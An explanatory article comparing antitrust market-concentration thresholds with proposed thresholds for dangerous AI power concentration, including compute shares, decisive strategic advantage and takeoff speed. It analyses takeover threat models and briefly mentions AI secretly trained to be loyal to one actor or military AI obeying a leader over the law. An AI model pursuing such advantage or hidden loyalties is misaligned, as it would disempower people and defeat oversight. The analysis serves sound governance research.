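# When does control of AI become dangerous? Proposed thresholds and how they differ from ordinary market concentration

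## How does dangerous control of AI differ from a monopoly?

Control of artificial intelligence (AI) means the ability to decide who builds, runs and uses advanced AI systems, and for what purposes. AI governance researchers have proposed several thresholds, each a level of some quantity or ability beyond which one actor's control of AI would endanger everyone else. The actor may be a company, a state, a coalition, or a group of people small enough to act as one. Competition officials have similarly watched for decades for firms whose market share passes a set figure. But they are guarding against a milder harm, and a firm can pass all of their thresholds and still have no way to make anyone obey it.

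Most of the proposals involve *compute*, the computing power of specialised AI chips. Developers use compute to train a model, which means adjusting it using enormous amounts of data, and then to run it for users. An actor with more compute can train a stronger model and run more copies of it at once. The strongest models at any given time are called *frontier models*. Nvidia designs chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, cloud companies fill data centres with them, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models in those data centres. Each of these businesses is a separate market with its own leading firms.

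### The lines that competition law already draws

A firm's market share is its part of all the sales in a market over some period. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold those sales. It is usually measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%, for an index of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. Squaring makes large firms count disproportionately, so the index is close to zero in a market of many tiny firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has all the sales. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the merging firms' shares, so if the two smaller firms in the example merged, it would rise by 2 × 20 × 20 = 800 points to 3,400.

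US officials use the index to screen mergers. Under *Guideline 1* of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and meets one of two other conditions. Either the market ends up above 1,800 points, which the agencies call highly concentrated, or the merged firm has more than 30% of the market. The companies can rebut the presumption, but they need stronger evidence the further the numbers exceed these thresholds.

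The index threshold and the share threshold cover different mergers. A market of five equal firms has an index of 2,000, so it counts as highly concentrated even though no firm has more than a fifth of it. A firm with 28% of a market that buys a firm with 3% crosses the share threshold, because the merged firm has 31% and the index rises by 168 points. This is true even if hundreds of tiny firms divide the rest of the market and the index stays below 1,000.

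These figures have changed with policy. Officials introduced the 1,800 and 100 levels in 1982, raised them to 2,500 and 200 points in 2010 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and restored the old levels in 2023. The 30% share comes from a 1963 Supreme Court ruling on a bank merger, in which the justices declined to name the smallest dangerous share but were "clear that 30% presents that threat". The 2023 guidelines are still in use. MLex's *US FTC Chairman Ferguson announces 2023 federal merger guidelines will remain* reports the decision to keep them, and Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, quotes an FTC lawyer on their usefulness for judging mergers between AI companies.

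Merger thresholds don't apply to a firm that grows without buying other companies. US judges assess such a firm under the Sherman Act, which sets no percentage. They ask whether the firm has monopoly power, which the FTC describes as a long-term ability to raise prices or exclude competitors, and then whether it gained or kept that position by improper means. A monopoly won with better products is legal. According to the FTC, courts typically do not find monopoly power where a firm has less than 50% of sales, and some require much more. *The Enigmas of Monopoly Power* (Hovenkamp, 2025) traces the required share through the case law. In the 1945 aluminium case, Judge Learned Hand thought 33% clearly too little, 64% doubtful and 90% enough. The appeal courts that have since named a figure mostly require between 65 and 80%. In the 2025 case against Meta, Judge James Boasberg observed that the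 Supreme Court had never found monopoly power in a company with less than 75%, and said Meta's share was almost certainly below 54%.

European law uses the term "dominance" and presumes it at a lower market share. The European Court of Justice has held that very large market shares are in themselves evidence of a dominant position, except in exceptional circumstances, and that 50% is such a share. On 3 September 2026 the European Commission adopted its first guidelines on dominant firms that shut out competitors and withdrew the enforcement guidance it had used since 2009, according to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU* (Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty is the rule against abuse of dominance). Under the new guidelines, dominance is generally unlikely below a 40% share, though still possible, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines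 on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026). The Court's 50% threshold does not depend on the Commission, which accepts in the guidelines that the courts have final authority on interpretation.

Dominance is not illegal in Europe either. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), a company may become dominant on its merits, but it then has a special responsibility not to distort competition, and conduct that might be lawful for a small firm can become an abuse.

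### Nvidia at 83%

Nvidia's position in AI chips is a convenient test because it is about as lopsided as large markets get. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by the AI risk researchers Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Squaring that share gives 6,889, and a single rival with the remaining 17% would add 289 points. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for this market therefore lies between 6,889 and 7,178, nearly four times the level at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated.

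| Line | What crossing it triggers | Nvidia at 83% |
|---|---|---|
| US mergers: index above 1,800, with a rise above 100 (Department of Justice) | Agencies presume the merger illegal; the companies may rebut | Crosses it by buying any rival with more than about 0.6% of sales |
| US mergers: merged share above 30%, with a rise above 100 (Department of Justice) | The same presumption | Crosses it with the same purchase |
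| US monopoly power: rarely below 50%, often 65–80% (Hovenkamp) | The court goes on to examine the firm's conduct | Above the whole range |
| EU dominance: 50% (European Court of Justice) | A special responsibility not to distort competition | Well above |

The share alone would not settle a case. It covers a single quarter, while courts look for a lasting position, and it measures the value of chips sold, not the computing power in use. A judge would also have to decide which products belong in the market, for example whether to count chips that a cloud company designs for its own data centres.

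Hovenkamp argues that how well a firm's market share indicates its power depends on how rivals can respond. A firm has power over the market price if it can raise the price by selling less. Even a firm with a 90% share cannot do this if rivals can expand instantly and at no cost, but a fairly low share is enough if rivals cannot expand at all. He warns that digital products often resemble the case of easy expansion, because one more user costs a social network almost nothing. AI chips look more like the opposite case. TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, according to Stead and Hobbs, so a challenger to Nvidia will usually need capacity in the same factories. An 83% share of chips is therefore probably better evidence of market power than an 83% share of an app market.

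A US court has found that Google had monopoly power in search at a similar level. According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, the judge relied on Google's market share, which had been above 80% since at least 2009, on high barriers to entry, and on an internal study that found Google could make its search product worse without losing revenue.

### Why a monopolist cannot simply give orders

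The European Commission lists the harms as higher prices, worse products, less innovation and less choice, and its intended remedy is a market that new firms can still enter. These harms fall on people as buyers or on firms as would-be sellers. A buyer facing a monopolist still has options, though poor ones, such as paying the price, buying less, waiting, or investing in an alternative. Both the buyer and the monopolist are also subject to a government. Microsoft had more than 90% of the market for personal computer operating systems when US authorities sued it, but a court could still rule against it, and it settled the case by agreeing to end some of the conduct it had used against rival browsers.

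Nvidia could charge more for its chips, ration the best of them or favour some customers over others, but it could not tax those customers, arrest them or ignore a court judgment against it. Once it sells a chip, the buyer decides what to train on it. Its customers also include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute and can afford to design substitutes for Nvidia's chips.

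The distinction between dangerous control and monopoly is less clear when a firm sells something indispensable that has no substitute, because it can then do more than overcharge. If a country's hospitals, banks and army all ran on one firm's AI, a threat to withdraw it would be coercion. How well the threat worked would depend on how long the country could manage without the service and whether its government could seize the machines. European judges have also partly treated concentration as a question of power. In the 2022 Google Android case, the EU's General Court linked users' interest in having more than one source of information online to plurality in a democratic society, and the Commission repeats that passage in its new guidelines. But the case was still about conduct in a market, and the penalty assumed an authority able to impose it.

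### Power over resistance

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs draw on this to define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Market share does not measure the ability to overcome resistance. Nvidia's customers mostly want what it sells, so its sales figures give little information about whether it could get something they were determined to refuse.

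Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a scenario with three parts, which they call acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment. First, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire great economic, political, military or ideological power. Second, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the resulting order reinforces itself until nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

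An actor can acquire dangerous power through unequal access to the best AI models. That gap might open over years, in a sudden burst of AI-driven research, or instantly, because somebody hacks the systems or has secretly trained them to be loyal. Unequal access to hardware is another route, and Stead and Hobbs treat Nvidia's 83% as one of the conditions from which dangerous power might grow. An actor can also acquire such power when everybody has the same AI but that actor gains far more from it. For example, a government might add AI to an existing security service, or a developer might sell its systems to everyone and capture nearly all of the economic benefit.

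Disempowerment requires somebody to use power against others. Stead and Hobbs describe political forms of it (coups, mass surveillance, the capture of regulators), economic forms (the loss of wage income, or one supplier of essential systems dictating terms), military forms (a lead that neutralises other states' deterrents) and control over what people know and believe.

Entrenchment has the least in common with anything in competition law. Other people have always limited the power of rulers and chief executives. Generals, officials and board members might desert them, workers provide labour they need, rivals may overtake them, and successors may have different ideas. In Stead and Hobbs's account, AI could weaken each of these checks. Loyal AI systems could replace the inner circle and much of the workforce, a self-reinforcing lead could keep rivals permanently behind, and values built into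 AI systems could outlast the people who chose them. A society might also come to depend on the systems so heavily that it could no longer switch them off.

An actor could satisfy this definition without selling anything or having any market share. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes military AI systems trained to obey a head of state instead of the law, which would allow that leader to stage a coup with hardly any human help. Conversely, a firm could supply nearly all the world's AI chips and still obey the law.

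The definition is less useful as a warning. "Severely" and "meaningfully" are not quantities, and a despot who used AI to crush a country of fifty million people would fall outside the definition because he would not have disempowered most of humanity. Entrenchment also becomes apparent only when people try to undo the new order and fail, which is too late for a warning. A threshold that regulators could act on has to come earlier, around acquisition, and rely on a proxy that will sometimes flag an actor who would never have abused its position. How much that error matters depends on how likely the later steps are, which is disputed. 80,000 Hours considers the danger among the world's most pressing, but concedes that the path from seizing one institution to making every important decision might be long, and that lagging developers might catch up.

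Analysts have offered five main candidates for such a line.

- A majority of the world's AI computing power would let one actor train and run more AI than all its rivals combined.
- A decisive lead in capability would put one actor's AI so far ahead that its holder could dominate the world if it chose to, a position known as a decisive strategic advantage.
- Sole possession of automated AI research would mean that only one actor had AI systems able to do the whole work of improving AI, so that its progress could accelerate while everyone else's went on at the old pace.
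- Independence from human cooperation would arrive when an actor could govern, fight and produce with AI workforces and no longer needed soldiers, officials or employees who might refuse.
- A large share of gross world product, the total value of what the world economy produces in a year, would give one actor a weight without precedent, since by 80,000 Hours's count no country now earns more than a quarter of it and no company as much as 1%.

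## Is a majority of the world's AI computing power a danger line?

A majority of the world's AI compute is the simplest of the five candidate thresholds to state and the easiest to measure. Officials and researchers often write as if such a majority would obviously matter, but they rarely explain why the critical level should be one half. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, warns that a small number of corporations and countries control most of the compute, talent and data that frontier AI needs. It is concerned about accountability as well as monopoly, since a few boardrooms could steer AI for the whole world. But several companies and countries hold that majority together, so the warning implies no limit for any one of them.

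Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, call compute an increasingly crucial economic and political resource, and warn that regulators, governments or companies could abuse centralised control of it. Stead and Hobbs count unequal access to hardware among the routes to extreme power. Neither group specifies what percentage of the world's compute would be dangerous to control. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US foreign-policy think tank, instead argues that democracies should build partnerships that let them "collectively dominate" the AI value chain, from natural resources to the finished service.

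Compute is still a natural basis for a threshold because outsiders can observe it. Heim and colleagues point out that training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which nobody can buy or run unnoticed. Governments can count and withhold chips much more easily than ideas or data. Regulators' existing compute thresholds, such as 10^26 operations for training a single model, are absolute amounts rather than shares of the world total.

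### How compute turns into power

Heim and colleagues attribute the link between compute and stronger models to scaling laws, patterns in which a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as its developer uses more compute. They report that the compute used for leading AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, and that this growth drove much of the progress in the systems' capabilities.

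To estimate how many AI workers a stock of chips can run, analysts usually count the chips in H100-equivalents, which express computing power as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100 chip. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects a world stock of 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, with 15 to 20 million held by the leading AI company. On 6% of its compute, that company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent model, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, or roughly one copy per H100-equivalent. The estimate of copies and their speed depends on the scenario's fast software progress, and Dean considers it much less secure than the estimates of chip production.

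Running AI researchers uses only part of the compute that research needs. In Dean's projection, running the AI workers takes 5 to 10% of the leading company's compute, while their experiments take 35% and generating synthetic training data takes another 20%. An actor could therefore have all the AI researchers it wanted and still lack the chips to test their ideas.

All of this explains why more compute is better than less. The case for drawing the line at one half is that only a holder of more than half would outweigh all its rivals if they pooled their compute.

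*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, contains the most developed version of this argument, though it concerns economic output instead of compute. It supposes that advanced AI lets an economy turn output into more labour, and labour into more output, so that larger economies grow faster. A country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest, because the others could trade among themselves and act as a bloc with three quarters. A country or bloc with more than half could refuse to trade and still outgrow the rest. If 100 people each controlled an equal part of the economy, 51 of them could unite and leave the other 49 economically irrelevant. Forethought calls the argument speculative and says it holds its conclusions lightly.

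### What a bare majority is worth

A side with 51% of the world's compute has only 1.04 times as much as a single rival with the other 49%. If each side used 6% of its share of Dean's 100 million H100-equivalents to run AI workers, the majority holder would have about 3.1 million and its rival about 2.9 million. A 4% surplus seems unlikely to let one side dictate to the other.

An actor with 40% of the world's AI computing power that faces three rivals with 20% each could train a model with twice as much compute as any of them could use, though it has only two thirds of what the three have together. It has far more room to act against any single opponent than an actor with 51% that faces one rival with 49%. Yet a threshold at one half would cover the 51% holder but not the 40% holder.

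In Forethought's growth model, a small majority could still become important. An economy of starting size Y₀ reaches the size Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t) after time t, where the constant k sets the pace. If two stocks of compute grew by this rule from 51 and 49, the larger would have to grow about 25-fold before it was twice the size of the smaller. Starting from 60 and 40, it would only have to double. A leader with 40 facing three separate rivals with 20 each would reach half of the total by doubling, despite starting without a majority. If the rivals pooled their compute at the start, they would pull ahead instead, and the leader's share would fall to a third by the time the pool had doubled. In this example, whether the rivals pool their compute matters more than whether the leader has passed 50%.

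Compute does not currently grow by such a rule. Companies buy chips with money from customers and investors, and smaller holders can raise it faster than large ones. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. With growth this fast, shares can change quickly. If the stock tripled again and the holder of 51% bought only a quarter of the new chips, its share would fall to 34% within a year. A holder of 25% that bought 60% of the new chips would rise to 48%. Under these conditions, a majority holder is far from the entrenched position in Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration, unless it can also control who gets the next chips.

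A holder's share of the world's compute also doesn't show how the holder uses it. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A holder of 51% that split its compute evenly would have 25.5% for research. A rival that put its whole 49% into research would have nearly twice as much, but no compute left to serve customers.

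### Effective compute

An actor's AI capability depends on its software as well as its chips. Better software lets a developer train an equally capable model, or run the same number of AI workers, on fewer chips. *Effective compute* accounts for both by multiplying the quantity of compute by the efficiency of the software that runs on it.

Suppose software efficiency triples each year. One actor holds 60% of the world's compute but runs software a year behind that of its only rival, which holds the other 40%. If the older software has an efficiency of 1, the newer software has an efficiency of 3. The majority holder then has an effective compute of 60 × 1 = 60, half its rival's 40 × 3 = 120.

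By the same arithmetic, any lead in chips disappears when the delay equals the time software takes to improve by the ratio between the two holdings. The tripling is an assumption, so the table also shows the result if efficiency only doubles each year.

| Share of world compute | Advantage over everyone else combined | Software delay that cancels it, if efficiency doubles yearly | If efficiency triples yearly |
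|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 to 1 | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 19 months | 12 months |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 38 months | 24 months |

A delay of two or three weeks is enough to erase a bare majority, and one developer's release might precede another's by about that long. A share of 75% or 90% is much harder to erase.

Developers can find large efficiency gains. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly published model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The efficiency gain is probably smaller than 90-fold, because parameters are not the same as compute and a few benchmarks do not test everything a larger model can do. Specialised systems can need even less compute. Heim and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2 predicted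 the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level with about a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4.

Whether software can make up for a shortage of chips depends on how quickly new methods spread. If everyone soon learns them, everyone's effective compute rises in the same proportion, and whoever has the most chips is still ahead. Heim and colleagues argue more generally that cheaper training lets more developers reach any given level of capability, but that the largest holders of compute will probably still reach the highest level first, as long as more compute keeps producing better models.

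Forethought thinks that leaks are hard to stop. OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance, and rivals can train their own models on the outputs of any system a company sells access to. A reader replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong expects the leaks to stop once AI systems do the research, because no human would know the secrets or be there to spy. Even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else with a head start of years or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo. If the reply is right, dominance does not require a majority of compute.

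Recent evidence gives some support to doubts that chips alone determine who leads in AI. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI rented, yet in May 2026 Epoch described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. This is weak evidence about the role of software, though, because Meta also uses its chips to choose what people see on Instagram.

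### Who has the compute now

The newest comprehensive ownership figures are for the end of 2025, when Google held the most AI computing power, about 5 million H100-equivalents or a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The 85 people who had answered *What will the highest percentage of overall compute capacity* (2025) on the forecasting site Metaculus expected the largest holder's share at the start of 2028 to be 25.4%, almost the same as Google's.

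These figures conflict with Stead and Hobbs's claim that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds of the world's compute. The two-thirds figure appears to cover those three plus Meta and Oracle, since Epoch AI has also described the five together as controlling "about two-thirds". Meta owns roughly 10% of the total, which leaves only about 61% for the other four. Without Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google probably have a little over half.

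The developers of frontier models have much smaller shares, because many of them rent computing power. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 put OpenAI at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind at 1.58 million, Anthropic at 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory at 1.00 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) at 0.62 million. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Calculating shares also requires a world total, which is uncertain too. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and OpenAI used about 11% of them.

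| Who counts as the actor | Share of world AI compute | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| All Chinese companies | Just over 5% | Chips owned, end of 2025 |
| OpenAI | About 11% | Chips used, December 2025 |
| Google | About 25% | Chips owned, end of 2025 |
| The five leading US laboratories together | About 38% | Chips used, December 2025 |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google together | Probably a little over half | Chips owned, end of 2025 |
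| The five largest US owners together | 71% | Chips owned, end of 2025 |
| United States | About 75% | Computing power of AI clusters in the country, May 2025 |

The latest breakdown by country of location is older. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 about three quarters of the computing power of the world's AI clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. The 5% for Chinese companies is lower partly because it covers chips they have bought, wherever those chips are, and leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures the same ownership data in gigawatts of electrical power, which raises China's share to around 11%.

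Smuggling is unlikely to raise China's share of AI computing power much. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but 100,000 H100s would be only 0.5% of a stock of 20 million. China's own production is also small. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

All of these shares are measured in H100-equivalents, which are an imprecise unit. Epoch AI converts chips by their peak speed, but chips also differ in memory and software reliability. The conversion is most accurate for training and less accurate for running models. A regulator therefore could not tell from an estimate of 49% or 51% which side of the threshold an actor was on.

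### Who counts as one actor?

No company holds a majority of the world's AI computing power, but the United States as a whole does. Whether anyone has crossed the threshold therefore depends on which groups can act as a single organization.

An actor's share of AI computing power already depends on whether ownership or use is counted. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented compute to the cloud company that owns the chips, although the customer decides what to train on them. Control of use can also change without a sale. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents owned by its competitor xAI. xAI still owned the chips, but they now ran Anthropic's models. The user has more control day to day, but the owner has the stronger position in a crisis because it can refuse to renew the contract or cut the customer off. A threshold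 would have to specify whether it counts ownership or use, or the same chips could count towards two actors' shares.

A government could merge several actors into one. In one branch of the *AI 2027* scenario, which a commenter quotes in the LessWrong discussion of *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the US president does this with the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. He effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of five trailing companies and sells most of their compute to the leader. On Epoch's figures, if OpenAI received all the compute of the other four leading US laboratories, its share would rise from 11% to about 38% without any new chips being made. That estimate assumes chips take three months to install. If they take six, only about 12 million were running at the end of 2025, and the merged laboratory would have a 51% majority.

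Dean projects something similar for China. He estimates that Chinese organisations used about 14% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 but devoted only a fifth of that, or 3% of the world total, to building the most advanced general AI. He expects China's overall share to stay near 12% until the end of 2027 while the country gathers it into a single national effort. A regulator who watched only national shares would miss a roughly fourfold increase in the share of world compute behind China's main project.

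On Epoch's figures for location, the United States has three times the compute of the rest of the world combined and five times that of China. But rival companies run those chips, sell AI services to foreigners and compete for the same customers, so the country does not act as a single actor. Forethought expects this competition to spread American technology abroad. It thinks a country could turn a majority into lasting dominance only with a strong, coordinated effort to keep its technology at home, which would mean blocking sales that its own companies want to make. Forethought suggests this could happen if a small group seized control of the country, or if the United States and its allies acted together against authoritarian states, as they have begun to do with export controls on chips.

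A coalition also faces the risk that its majority will split again. In Forethought's example, once 51 people have outgrown the other 49, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought doubts that this risk would deter a bloc with a shared ideology such as democracy, because no smaller faction would have an equally strong reason to break away.

The United States would dominate the coalition that the Carnegie Endowment envisions. With every country except China as a member, the coalition would hold 85% of the world's AI compute, and the United States alone would hold 75%, or about 88% of the coalition's total. It would therefore keep a majority of the world's compute even if every other member left. The other members' bargaining power comes from supply chains that no country can quickly reproduce alone. The Netherlands has ASML, whose machines chip factories depend on, and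 Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC. Neither country has much AI compute of its own, so a threshold based on compute shares would overlook both.

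## How large a lead in AI capability would be decisive?

Compute is dangerous because of the AI it makes possible, so a threshold could be defined in terms of the AI itself. That threshold would be a *decisive strategic advantage*, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead in technology and other respects large enough to allow "complete world domination".

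Later writers have changed the threshold by redefining decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely, so an actor that could win any war for only the next two years would not qualify. Pimpale's test in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* is narrower. The holder must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance, and it must plausibly have the political will to do so. A bioweapon that killed nearly everyone might pass this test if a terrorist group held it, but not if a democracy did.

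Bostrom's definition of a decisive lead doesn't require the holder to be willing to use it. He thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only nuclear power. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured threatening or launching a first strike, but the government did neither. Bostrom's definition suits a warning threshold better than one that requires willingness, because nobody can be sure in advance what the holder of such a lead will do.

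### Why the speed of takeoff matters

Bostrom starts from the length of the *takeoff*, the transition from AI at roughly human level to AI far beyond it. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project to begin will almost certainly finish before another starts. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it together and none is likely to get far enough ahead. A takeoff of intermediate length could produce either outcome.

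Bostrom compared possible durations of an AI takeoff with the gaps between the superpowers in six strategic Cold War technologies, including the atomic bomb and the satellite launcher. The second superpower followed the first after roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. Gaps like these are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Imitation tends to narrow them, though Bostrom warns that a follower who falls too far behind may no longer be able to use the leader's ideas.

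A lead can also be shorter than the takeoff and still be enough. In one of Bostrom's examples of a year-long takeoff, the AI takes nine months to reach the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than the outside world does, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. When the leader finishes, a rival that started six months later is still three months short of the point where its own progress would accelerate. The leader could then disable the rival's project. The example depends on AI speeding up its own development, which is the subject of the threshold for automated AI research.

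### Can a slow takeoff produce a decisive lead?

Pimpale expects current methods, which depend on long training runs, to produce a takeoff of months to years at the fastest, and considers a decisive advantage less likely in that case. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that such an advantage was plausible even in a soft takeoff. For the sake of argument, he accepted AI researcher Paul Christiano's expectation that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

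Kokotajlo first estimated that a lead of about 30 years would have been decisive in the past 300 years. He compared countries from different periods using the Elo ratings from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have been rated 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He also noted that iron-hulled steamships made the best naval fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade.

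He then divided the 30 years by the expected acceleration. If progress is 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be decisive, and if it is 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 years (under four months) should be enough.

Kokotajlo thought a decisive lead was achievable. He argued that a project that kept its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones would pull ahead of its closest competitor, even if the rest of the world combined was innovating faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still didn't build a bomb until four years after the United States. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would gain the ability to take over.

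The historical step in Kokotajlo's argument is weak. Germany's army in 1939 relied on fuel, spare parts and foreign trade that the world of 1910 could not have supplied, and Kokotajlo says he is not a historian. He also miscalculates the size of the lead. In his scenario, leaks reduce it to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but six months at 10 to 100 times the industrial-era pace equals 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead equals 30 years of industrial-era progress only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

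Kokotajlo found a more serious problem himself and withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 300 secret ideas and its rival discovers 100 a year, the rival is three years behind. If faster research raises the rival's rate to 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months.

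The leader can keep its lead, measured in time, if all its progress comes from its own secrets. Kokotajlo compares two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, they act like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff would then be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

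This does not settle the matter, because a lead in ideas may be what wins wars, as a commenter on the review suggested. Kokotajlo agreed that there was probably a better model along those lines. Another commenter pointed out that leaks and spying depend on people and may not speed up as much as research does, which would make secrets easier to accumulate. Kokotajlo thought this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough.

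Other countries could also pool their research against a leader. Kokotajlo replies that AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, so sharing it is harder than organising a trade embargo. He adds that a successful coalition might itself gain a decisive advantage, in which case the danger would come from the coalition instead of the original leader.

### Months behind, multiples of capability, and specific abilities

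These arguments mix three ways of describing a lead: how many months behind a rival is, how many times more capable the leader is, and what the leader can do that the rival cannot prevent.

How much advantage a lead of a given number of months provides depends on how fast AI is progressing. Suppose we measure capability by the number of AI researchers of a fixed skill that an actor can run, and that this number doubles at regular intervals. The leader can then run 2^(lead time / doubling time) times as many researchers as the follower.

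| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage over a rival six months behind | Lag that gives a tenfold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.2 to 1 | 80 months |
| 6 months | 2 to 1 | 20 months |
| 2 months | 8 to 1 | 7 months |
| 1 month | 64 to 1 | 3 months |

If AI workforces double every two years, a rival six months behind has 84% of the leader's AI workforce, but if they double every month, it has less than 2%. A regulator who set the threshold at six months would therefore judge a lead dangerous too early when growth is slow and too late when it is fast.

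Expressing a lead in AI capability as a multiple doesn't show what the leader could do with it. Suppose a country's missile defence can stop 90% of incoming warheads. A rival with 1,000 warheads could still land 100 of them. To bring that down to one, the defence would have to stop 99.9%. The country's AI could become many times more capable without raising the defence to 99.9%, and a modest further improvement could then be enough to do so.

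Specific abilities come closest to what Bostrom means by "decisive," but they are the hardest to observe, because the holder has strong reasons to hide them and may not know whether they work until it uses them.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether any level of AI capability would give its holder a decisive advantage over anyone even one level behind, as advocates of a race seem to imagine. AI might instead improve military strength continuously, so that one step gives an edge but not domination. A decisive advantage would then require a lead of several steps, which is harder to build up.

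### Would a nuclear-armed rival have to give in?

A weaker state with nuclear weapons can still destroy a stronger state's cities. For this kind of deterrence to work, Pimpale writes, the victim's leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, enough of their weapons must survive the first strike, and the damage must matter to the attacker. An actor has no decisive advantage over a nuclear power unless it can break at least one of these conditions.

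*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike benefits the attacker. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, I the loss from attempting it, and V the value of winning. The attacker is indifferent when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so it gains from attacking only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π.

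If D is 100 and I is 1, an attacker with a 50% chance of success must value victory at more than 102, slightly more than the damage it risks. That minimum falls to about 12 at a 90% chance of success and about 2 at 99%. Deterrence therefore weakens gradually as the leader grows more confident that a strike would succeed, and the confidence it needs depends on how much it values victory.

The paper then argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, would end deterrence, because the leader would dominate every domain and the loser could not launch a second strike. This conclusion depends on the leader's domination being absolute. If the loser's missile submarines survived, ordinary nuclear deterrence would apply again.

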